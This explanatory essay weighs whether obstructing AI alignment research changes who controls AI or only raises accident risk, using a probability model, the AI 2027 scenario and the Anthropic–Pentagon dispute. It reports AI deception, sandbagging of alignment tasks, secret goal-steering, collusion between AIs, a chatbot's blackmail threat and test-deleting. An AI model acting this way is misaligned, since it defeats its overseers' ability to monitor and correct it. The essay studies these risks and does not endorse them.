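# Does obstructing AI alignment research change who controls AI, or only raise the risk of accidents?

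## What does it mean to obstruct alignment research, and why would anyone do it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and on testing whether they do. Its supporters see it as a safety measure because, without it, a powerful system might act on goals that nobody chose. Some critics worry that success would make the owners of a powerful AI powerful too, because it would reliably do what they want. Those owners may be a company, a state or a political faction that the critics have good reason to fear. A few of these critics conclude that alignment research should be kept secret or stopped.

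Acting on that conclusion might keep power away from the feared group, or it might only make accidents more likely. If AI keeps getting more capable in the meantime, the outcome depends on claims that people often confuse with one another, partly because several of the key words have more than one meaning.

### Alignment, accidents and misuse

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training a model on more code so that it can write longer programs. Alignment research includes checking whether that model deletes failing tests to make its programs look finished. The two fields overlap, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product, and some training methods belong to both.

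Here, a misaligned AI means one that pursues goals none of its makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of a system's developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. That is too broad for a discussion about power, because a surveillance system that perfectly obeyed a secret police force would be misaligned with society and aligned with the police. The report also gives a real example of misalignment, in which an early version of a leading chatbot sent one user a message threatening blackmail, hacking and exposure. It counts the chatbot as misaligned because nobody intended that output.

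Alignment also comes in two kinds. One is intent alignment, which a system has if it tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses nearly this definition and traces it to Paul Christiano's post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). The system has to try, but it doesn't have to succeed. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator wants apples has intent alignment, even if the operator wanted pears.

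A system has value alignment if it follows moral or legal standards that can override its operators. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to leave a known defect out of a safety filing. An agent with intent alignment would leave it out, while one with value alignment would refuse. According to *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers in the field), people often mean different kinds of alignment when they use the word, so they disagree less than they think. The post associates work on methods close to today's mostly with following a particular person's instructions, and more theoretical work mostly with giving a system good values.

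Critics who fear obedient AI have much less reason to object to research into AI that refuses unlawful orders. They still have some reason, because someone has to choose the alignment target, meaning the person or group whose goals the makers build the system to follow, and someone has to write the standards.

Accident risk is the chance of serious harm from misaligned AI. Misuse is harm that people do with a system that obeys them. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent deletes the patient records because its training rewarded only a smaller bill. That would be an accident, whereas it would be misuse if the hospital's owner ordered the agent to find a politician's medical history and it did. Better intent alignment makes this kind of accident less likely but may well make this kind of misuse easier.

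### Two meanings of "control"

Control of AI can mean whether a system's operators can steer it, or who those operators are. *Positive Alignment* (2026) uses the first sense, describing a controllable system as one that humans can steer, constrain and override. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) raises the second, asking "whose control, exactly?" in a footnote to a quotation about "our" control of AI.

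Suppose a city runs its power grid with an AI system. If a new party wins the election and takes over the energy department, different people steer the system, but it is as steerable as before. If the system stops responding to commands, the city has lost control in the first sense, and it no longer makes much sense to ask which party controls it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to somebody, and one group can have it while another has lost it in the same situation. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. So control need not pass to someone else when one party loses it, and an obstructor who hopes to take control away from a feared group cannot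 assume that anybody better will receive it.

Alignment can also give a developer more control and a user less. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system its developer has aligned successfully may refuse a user's instruction because the instruction conflicts with its training. The paper also distinguishes alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable by its developer, but a developer might also keep an unaligned system in check with enough other safety measures. These could include restricting what the system can access and monitoring what it does. As the paper notes, it is disputed whether any such measures can be enough for a highly capable system. If they can, even for a while, a feared group could get a lot of useful work out of AI that it never learned to align.

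### The forms of obstruction

Obstruction here means any deliberate act that leaves less alignment knowledge available than there would otherwise have been. It takes several forms, each different from opposing AI development itself.

The simplest way to obstruct alignment research is to refuse to do it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against taking technical safety jobs at the leading AI companies. One of its complaints is that a popular careers site lists such jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about what the author regards as the companies' risky past behaviour. Someone who opposes AI development would also turn down ordinary engineering jobs at those companies, and would prefer that the jobs did not exist, because the engineers can keep developing AI even if people refuse the alignment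 work.

People also leave the field without wanting to obstruct it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI systems within human control. His departure may set the field back as much as a principled refusal would.

A second form is to defund or ban alignment research. A government could cancel its grants, or a company could close its alignment team, while still paying for bigger models. The closest thing to an example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up to work out how to align AI far more capable than people. zilanqian, in *Value alignment is a pseudo concept* (a personal newsletter, so a weak source), says that OpenAI promised the team four years and 20% of its computing resources but disbanded it after ten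 months. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had just resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On his account the motive was commercial rather than to keep power from a feared group, so the case only illustrates a cut to alignment research while development continues.

A pause on AI development, by contrast, would stop training runs while alignment research continues. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists, among its options, pausing frontier AI until people know how to solve the alignment problem and the problems that would remain after it. Ending such a pause would depend partly on the alignment researchers' results.

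Withholding publication means doing the research but showing it to few people or nobody. This is a milder form of obstruction than preventing the research, because insiders can still use the results and the results can leak. Opponents of AI development often favour secrecy about capability results, because publishing them can help every competitor build stronger systems. But a competitor who never sees an alignment result keeps all of its capabilities and has one fewer tool for making its systems behave as intended.

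The most ambitious form is selective denial, in which researchers share alignment results widely but withhold them from one rival. For example, laboratories in allied countries might share a test for deceptive behaviour with each other but not with the laboratories of a hostile state. Public proposals for this are hard to find. The closest is advice to do interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and share it only with selected people. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects such advice, but the purpose is to stop the results from speeding up capability research, not to keep them from a particular rival. Export controls on computer chips are meant to make a rival's AI weaker, whereas withholding alignment results leaves it as strong as before and less predictable.

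People can fear concentrated power without wanting to obstruct alignment research. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that AI companies make unilateral decisions affecting large parts of humanity without oversight. It calls for restrictions on research into advanced AI itself.

### Who argues for what

Few people defend obstruction outright. Andrew Sauer goes furthest, arguing on the forum LessWrong that people should not develop alignment techniques at all, because he expects most of those who might get hold of them to do worse things than an indifferent AI that kills everyone. "The Alignment Trap", an essay on the same site, makes the milder suggestion that researchers consider keeping safety advances private, since publishing them could help people build tools for centralised control.

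Other critics of alignment research could be mistaken for allies of these two. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but he does not want misaligned AI and denies that he is dismissing the risk of it. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* that work on the safety problems company leaders and policymakers already understand has low or even negative value. He wants researchers to take up the problems that both groups overlook, which would redirect their effort without reducing it.

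The post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that the risk of catastrophe is higher if researchers solve intent alignment before they know how to align AI with values that a society has chosen democratically. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually every intellectual task, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to hold back research on intent alignment and put more money into research on aligning AI with democratically chosen values.

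In *Position*, a conference paper, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn that censors and propagandists can use alignment methods. Their warning could easily serve as an argument for obstruction, but they expressly reject a halt because they consider alignment necessary to prevent serious harm. They also describe, without adopting it, a libertarian case for stopping. On this view, adults may be entitled to whatever information they ask for, in which case the tricks that get around a model's refusals help safeguard freedom. This motive is separate from fear of a particular group, and someone could hold it without any opinion about who will lead in AI.

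### The argument for obstruction

The strategy rests on four premises.

1. Aligned AI gives great power to the people who control it.
2. A feared group is likely to be those people.
3. Less alignment research reduces the power that this group will have.
4. The added accident risk is worth bearing.

If all four are true, someone who fears the group has a reason to obstruct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung carefully defend the first. They consider AGI that could dominate all of humanity if it tried. An AGI with full intent alignment pursues human goals, so its controllers can use that ability for whatever goals they have, including thoughtless or malicious ones. They quote the philosopher Simon Friederich, who thinks a near-monopoly on such systems may confer "power that is far superior to that provided by any technology today". The controllers could take over covertly, or use the AGI to manipulate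 a population into accepting them as leaders. If the system were not aligned enough, they could not carry out such a plan, because it would not reliably act on their goals.

How much alignment is "enough" depends on the context, so a system with noticeable faults might still serve a would-be dictator. The strength of the argument also depends on the assumption that the AI is powerful. For current systems, the paper claims only that the same tension might exist in a less severe form. It does not recommend obstruction. It describes a takeover by misaligned AGI as a catastrophe in its own right, argues that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid adding to misuse risk, and presents technical safeguards and, above all, good governance as the main hope.

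The second premise is a forecast about markets and politics. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* describes how it could come true. If economies of scale leave a few large corporations building all the competitive AI systems, developers or governments could gain an unprecedented ability to concentrate power. In that case, the commenter says, it would not be totally unreasonable to direct some of the concern at alignment research as well as at corporate policy.

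How much an obstructor needs to predict depends on how many people the "feared group" includes. An obstructor who fears one company or one state has to be fairly confident about who will be ahead, because published alignment research would also have helped the groups that the obstructor prefers. Someone like Sauer, who distrusts nearly everybody, hardly needs to predict the winner, since whoever wins will be somebody he fears. But he has no acceptable human winner to protect, so he has to believe that it would be better if no human won.

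That belief came up in the same discussion, where a participant pointed out that, on some views, extreme concentration of power could be worse than extinction, and alignment work might then be bad even if there is no good alternative to it. The post's author had little sympathy for this position and answered that anyone who would rather see all humans lose power than see some humans keep it should argue for that directly. The fourth premise does not always require such an extreme view. A person with fairly ordinary values could accept the trade if they believed that the extra accident risk was small and the reduction in the risk of tyranny was large.

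Either way, there has to be a reduction to weigh, and the third premise claims that there is one. This premise could be true in three ways. The feared group's leaders might see that alignment is unsolved and hold their system back. The belief that decision-makers behave this way is called the halt assumption. The group might also fall behind because of a high alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. But this slows the group only if it tries to build an aligned system, and a less careful group can skip that work. Finally, the group might build the system, switch it on and find that it cannot make the system do what it wants. The group would then have failed to get the power it was after, but a very capable AI would be running with goals that nobody gave it.

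## If AI is built anyway, who gains when alignment fails?

If AI development continues and a shortage of alignment research slows nobody down, obstructing that research can change only whether the finished system does what its makers want. A simple probability model is enough to work out who loses power and who gains it when the system doesn't.

### A model with two probabilities

In the model, someone builds a single decisive system, an AI so capable that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else. The feared group builds it with probability q, and someone else builds it with probability 1 − q. The system is aligned with its builder's goals with probability a, whoever the builder is. The feared group therefore controls AI with probability q·a, others control it with probability (1 − q)·a, and nobody controls it with probability 1 − a.

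For example, let q be 0.6 and let obstruction lower a from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Who controls AI | Before (a = 0.7) | After (a = 0.5) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feared group | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Others | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Nobody (misaligned AI) | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

The feared group's chance of control falls by 12 percentage points, as the obstructor hoped. But the others' chance falls by 8 points, and misaligned AI's chance rises by 20. If people do end up in control, the feared group is still in charge 60% of the time, because *a* multiplies both groups' chances and so doesn't change their ratio.

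A policy that lowered q, the feared group's chance of building the system, would do better. If q fell from 0.6 to about 0.43 while a stayed at 0.7, the group's chance of controlling AI would also drop to 0.30, but the others' chance would rise to 0.40 and the risk of misaligned AI would not change.

No human gains when alignment fails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could put itself at the top of the international order, but a system that escaped human control might take that position instead. Such a system could harm people without being hostile, for instance by using up resources they need while pursuing something else.

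The figures in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone. The value of a is no easier to measure. The best available substitute is opinion. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. A starting value of 0.30 for misaligned AI is therefore not outlandish, though the question also covered causes other than AI and the respondents already work on such risks.

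Of the 59, 43 also wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they wanted only slightly less effort on misaligned AI. Memos circulated before the event may have influenced some of these answers, since a commenter complained that prominent ones had promoted the focus on human takeover. Still, they suggest that people who take both dangers seriously don't generally treat one as a remedy for the other.

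### When does the trade pay?

Whether an obstructor should accept the change in the table depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Write U(feared), U(others) and U(misaligned) for the values that the obstructor puts on them. The expected value of the future is then

a·[q·U(feared) + (1 − q)·U(others)] + (1 − a)·U(misaligned).

The part in square brackets is the average value of human control when it isn't yet known which humans will have it. Each point of probability that obstruction takes from a moves from that average to U(misaligned). So lowering a pays only if

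q·U(feared) + (1 − q)·U(others) < U(misaligned).

If misaligned AI has a value of 0 and control by others a value of 1, then with q at 0.6 the condition becomes 0.6·U(feared) + 0.4 < 0, so U(feared) has to be below −2/3. To favor obstruction, the obstructor must think that rule by the feared group would be worse than misaligned AI by more than two thirds of the gap between misaligned AI and rule by the others. Somebody who put rule by the feared group at −0.5 would already consider it worse than misaligned AI, which might mean human extinction, but obstruction would still lower the expected value from 0.07 to 0.05. At −1, obstruction would raise the expected value from −0.14 to −0.10.

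The condition is equivalent to a choice between the certainty of misaligned AI and a lottery with a 60% chance that the feared group controls AI and a 40% chance that somebody else does. Only a person who would choose misaligned AI over the lottery should obstruct alignment research. The model doesn't settle whether any human government could be bad enough to justify that choice, which is a question about values.

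The threshold depends heavily on q. On the same scale it is −(1 − q)/q, which is −4 if the feared group has a 20% chance of building the system and about −0.11 if it has a 90% chance. Somebody like Sauer, who distrusts nearly every possible winner, doesn't need q to be as high, because a low U(others) also brings the threshold closer to zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung lend some support to this distrust, writing that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that aligned AGI would confer.

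The LessWrong post *How does the extinction risk of misaligned AI compare to the suffering* comes close to assuming a q of 1. Its author expects the board and executives of a profit-seeking company to control the first transformative AI unless it is misaligned, and hypothesizes that aligned AI is more likely to produce a permanent dystopia than misaligned AI is to cause extinction. Even if this comparison is correct, it can't settle whether obstruction works, because the condition for that doesn't depend on a. In the example above, rule by the feared group is already more likely than misaligned AI, at 0.42 against 0.30, but obstruction still fails unless U(feared) is below −2/3.

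In this model, if lowering a from 0.7 to 0.5 is worthwhile, so is lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3, and so on until misaligned AI is certain. Someone who wants to reduce the feared group's chances a little and then stop needs a reason from outside the model.

Governments may face a similar trade. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could apply the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Such officials would get more for the risk than an obstructor does. Suppose that racing cuts a from 0.7 to 0.5 but also cuts the rival's chance of building the system from 0.6 to 0.4. The rival's chance of controlling AI falls to 0.20, and the officials' own side goes from 0.28 to 0.30. On these figures the gamble pays even if they think rule by the rival would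 be slightly better than misaligned AI. An obstructor accepts the same increase in accident risk and no preferred group gains anything. (Rendall and colleagues oppose racing all the same, partly because it could start a war, which this arithmetic ignores.)

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model's outcomes with a detailed story about the near future that has two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to do most of its AI research. One of its AI systems, Agent-4, develops its own goals and secretly tries to make its successor serve them instead of the company's.

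Monitoring by an older model shows that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts it, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting reasoning about deception and takeover. This evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to carry on.

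In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, becomes such a good adviser that the authorities almost always do what it recommends. The Chinese system is also misaligned, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, supposedly for the benefit of both countries. In 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, so OpenBrain's executives, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party all lose.

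In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of safer models, ending in a superintelligence that obeys the committee. By then the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

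The authors think the committee might hand its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or might keep that power indefinitely.

The race ending keeps the committee from ruling, as someone who fears it would want, but everyone dies and no better ruler replaces it. The slowdown ending also shows that U(feared) is an average, because a group that controls AI might not abuse it. If an obstructor thought the committee had an even chance of giving up its power, and valued that outcome at 1, they would have to value its keeping power at less than −7/3 for the average to fall below −2/3.

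The story isn't evidence about how likely either ending is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it a forecast, say they wouldn't recommend either path, and admit that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment.

In the slowdown ending, China's AI is misaligned while America's is aligned, and the Chinese system secretly offers to betray its makers in return for a share of the resources in space. The Communist Party eventually falls, and the United States gains. So alignment failure in one project can shift power to another group if that group's system is aligned. The model can't produce this result because it has only one system and one value of *a*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) moves further from the model by placing two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. In a race that close, there might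 be no single decisive system.

### The argument of "Alignment to Evil"

In *Alignment to Evil*, the pseudonymous blogger Tetraspace considers the choice from the obstructor's point of view. She assumes that a superintelligence could steer the world towards almost any precise target. An organisation that solved the rest of alignment could choose the target, so a good future depends on that organisation's commitment to the common good. She thinks one likely failure is that the organisation ends up answering to an authoritarian. A ruler who understood what superintelligence could do would want control of the project, and could use the police and the army to take it. In the model, q would then have to include the chance that the feared group seizes a system somebody else built.

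She has this worry even about a global shutdown of superintelligence research, which she would otherwise favour. Governments would set the terms for ending the shutdown, and the research project that followed might solve alignment and then come under the control of the wrong people. She thinks that could be worse than extinction.

She thinks the idea that authoritarians are too foolish to solve alignment is reassuring but unreliable. On this view, a ruler who fires people for bringing bad news about a precise technical problem won't solve it, and everyone dies. Stalin promoted Lysenko, fired geneticists and failed to raise agricultural production, but he also employed nuclear physicists and got the bomb. An authoritarian could hire people who are both loyal and competent.

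Some of those people might have good motives. They would see that if they refused, someone incompetent would get the job and might destroy the world. So they would stay and do the work well, and the authoritarian would end up controlling the world. Tetraspace sees no straightforward way out. Either these people cooperate because so much is at stake, or they refuse on principle and let the ruler's project kill everyone.

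Then she asks whether she would rather the world ended than risk such a dystopia. In a footnote she lists what a person with little influence could do about it, including withholding any future help with alignment or with pausing AI, and advising people to donate to charities other than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a shutdown. She doesn't recommend any of this, because she finds the idea overcomplicated and it would mean deciding the fate of a great many people.

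She concludes that the decision doesn't have to be made yet. She expects AI research on its present course to kill everybody, authoritarians included, so there is nothing to gain by fighting over it. A shutdown would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, and insisting on "no authoritarians" at this stage would lose it. People alive when a shutdown ends can decide how to keep superintelligence away from tyrants, and they will know more than she does.

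Her pessimism about alignment matters more here than her fear of tyranny. If a is already close to zero, obstruction can barely reduce the feared group's chance of controlling AI. With q at 0.6 and a at 0.05, that chance is 0.03, so even abolishing alignment research could reduce it by only three percentage points. Obstruction can reduce it most when alignment would otherwise probably succeed, but that is also when obstruction adds most to the risk of an accident.

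### What the model assumes

The model holds q fixed, which assumes that alignment research doesn't affect who builds the decisive system. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead when it returns to alignment work. If obstruction helped the feared group get ahead, so that q rose to 0.84 as a fell to 0.5, that group would be back at 0.42 and the others would have 0.08. If obstruction held the feared group back instead, q would have to fall to 0.44 for the others to keep their original 0.28.

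Developers also proceed regardless of unsolved problems. If they stopped whenever obstruction left a problem unsolved, the extra 20 points in the table would go to delay instead of misaligned AI, and the obstructor would have a much better case. The committee in *AI 2027* does slow down, but because of evidence from alignment work. An international agreement could restrain developers more directly. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, now supports a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a way to reduce both loss of control and concentrated power.

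This also assumes that no one becomes more or less careful. In reality, a developer with fewer alignment tools might test more thoroughly or give its systems less freedom, so *a* would fall by less than the lost research suggests. Conversely, Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent progress on alignment could make companies and governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about nuclear weapons.

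This assumes that obstruction reduces every group's chance of building an aligned system by the same amount. Suppose instead that it reduced the feared group's chance by 30 points and everyone else's by 10. The threshold for U(feared) would move from −2/3 to about −0.22, so obstruction would be easier to justify. If the feared group lost 10 points and everyone else lost 30, the threshold would move to −2. The case for obstruction therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can aim it at one group.

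The model also treats all alignment research as alike. In *AI 2027*, the methods that let researchers read an AI's thoughts also make it harder for a few executives to give the AI a secret loyalty to themselves. Blocking that research would remove an obstacle to a coup as well as a protection against accidents.

Finally, the worked example assumes that a builder whose system is misaligned gets nothing from it. *AI 2027* describes a counterexample, Safer-1, a misaligned model that OpenBrain can still use because people can read its reasoning and would notice it plotting. If builders kept control after a third of alignment failures, obstruction would lower the feared group's chance in the example from 0.48 to 0.40, a drop of 8 percentage points instead of 12.

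## What decides who leads in AI, and does alignment research matter to it?

The two-probability model assumed that alignment research doesn't affect q, the feared group's chance of building the decisive system. Much of what puts a developer ahead has no obvious link with alignment. A developer needs computing power to train and run its models, investors or customers to pay for it, and a government that lets it operate. An obstructor who turns down a job in alignment takes none of these away. But customers and governments may prefer systems that do as they are told. In that case, alignment research brings in money and contracts, and so affects q.

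### What a state can do to a developer

A government can help or hurt a developer without changing its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, experienced this in 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history that neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special versions for national security work. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

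That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. He said the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise.

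Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were somewhat inconsistent, since one implies that the company endangers national security and the other that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

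The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although she noted that the department could buy its AI from anyone. Hegseth had also labelled the company a risk under a second law, and in September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that label two to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but doesn't shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three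 major panel rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

So the state could take a large customer away from a leading developer in an afternoon, however good its models were, though doing so caused the state some difficulty. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a newspaper report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos. A good enough model gives its maker some bargaining power, but Anthropic evidently didn't have enough to keep two restrictions in its contract.

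To people who fear the state, this outcome looks like a government punishing the one supplier that objected to surveillance, while the government's supporters see an unelected company trying to run part of a war. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can decline the military's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", which is also an argument against concentrated power.

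The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department did with Claude. But alignment research still played a part in the dispute, because the appeals court worried about how Anthropic might build the model. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the court relied on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted that the company might mean well. They found it enough that Anthropic can train Claude to refuse requests and could in theory send out updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

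Anthropic lost a customer because of its skill at shaping what a model will refuse, so value alignment weakened the company in this case. That matters to someone who fears a company controlling AI. The case gives someone who fears state control very little reason to obstruct alignment research, because the department wanted models that would do anything lawful it asked, and Hegseth said it could get them from other vendors. Less alignment research overall wouldn't have given those vendors a reason to refuse.

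### How human feedback makes a model useful

The better evidence that alignment research builds power comes from the market. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may well continue with four more requests for recipes, because a web page could easily continue that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to answer the request.

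Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, at first with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI already sold access to. They hired 40 contractors and applied the method in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors themselves and some from OpenAI's customers.
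2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a score that predicts how much the contractors would like it.
3. The language model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Nobody had to read these answers.

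The researchers could then collect new rankings and repeat the last two steps. The reward model provides most of the benefit, because people judge a limited number of answers and it can then score as many as training requires.

The team called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where everything in the answer was supposed to come from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

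The training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the original next-word training into the third step, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

Someone who worries about power could fairly read this as a warning. A model with over 100 times as many parameters needs far more computing power to run, so alignment substituted for a great deal of hardware on the kinds of tasks customers requested. It seems, then, that a group with good alignment methods and modest computing power could compete with one that had poor methods and abundant computing power.

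The result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, though. The contractors judged which answer they preferred, and preferring a small model's answer doesn't mean that it can solve problems the large one can't. Nobody had trained the large model, GPT-3, to follow instructions, so the experiment compares a developer that has the method with one that has nothing like it. The paper came out in March 2022, and once every serious competitor has a similar method, that comparison can't explain why one of them is ahead.

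Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with broader human values. Whoever hires the contractors therefore chooses whose preferences the model is trained to follow.

### How much of ChatGPT was alignment?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about eight months later, and Nielsen thinks RLHF played a crucial part. Earlier chatbots often said offensive things. ChatGPT was far more polite, which users, governments and the press welcomed. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS couldn't recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. Nielsen thinks this success helped set off a "furious race" to superintelligence.

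Christiano disputes how much of this was due to his method. He defended his work in an early 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the argument in the comments is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much a piece of alignment research helped a company.

One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He gave RLHF most of the credit because he said it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano disagreed. OpenAI had released two versions of its model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and had used full RLHF only on the later one. The side-by-side comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for ordinary users,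 that it was easy to access, and that the public hadn't noticed how good these models had become. He thought training on well-written conversations alone would have had a very similar effect.

Other people's impressions were mixed. One commenter had repeatedly tried to get convincing dialogue out of text-davinci-002 with little success, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released. Another pointed to Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on prompts and training with sample dialogue. The two davinci versions might also have differed in their training data, which would make the comparison unreliable.

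Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, came out in early 2023 and behaved so erratically that the first commenter called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, it was a natural experiment in which RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. But that premise rested on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

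The two sides disagreed less about the total effect than about its cause. The commenter guessed that the world had invested between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, with a lot of uncertainty at the upper end. His $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano thought that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter expected a longer delay because money that follows ChatGPT goes more directly into building general AI than most AI spending, so he gave each such dollar three to five times the weight. All these figures are guesses from a comment thread, and nobody has a good way to check them.

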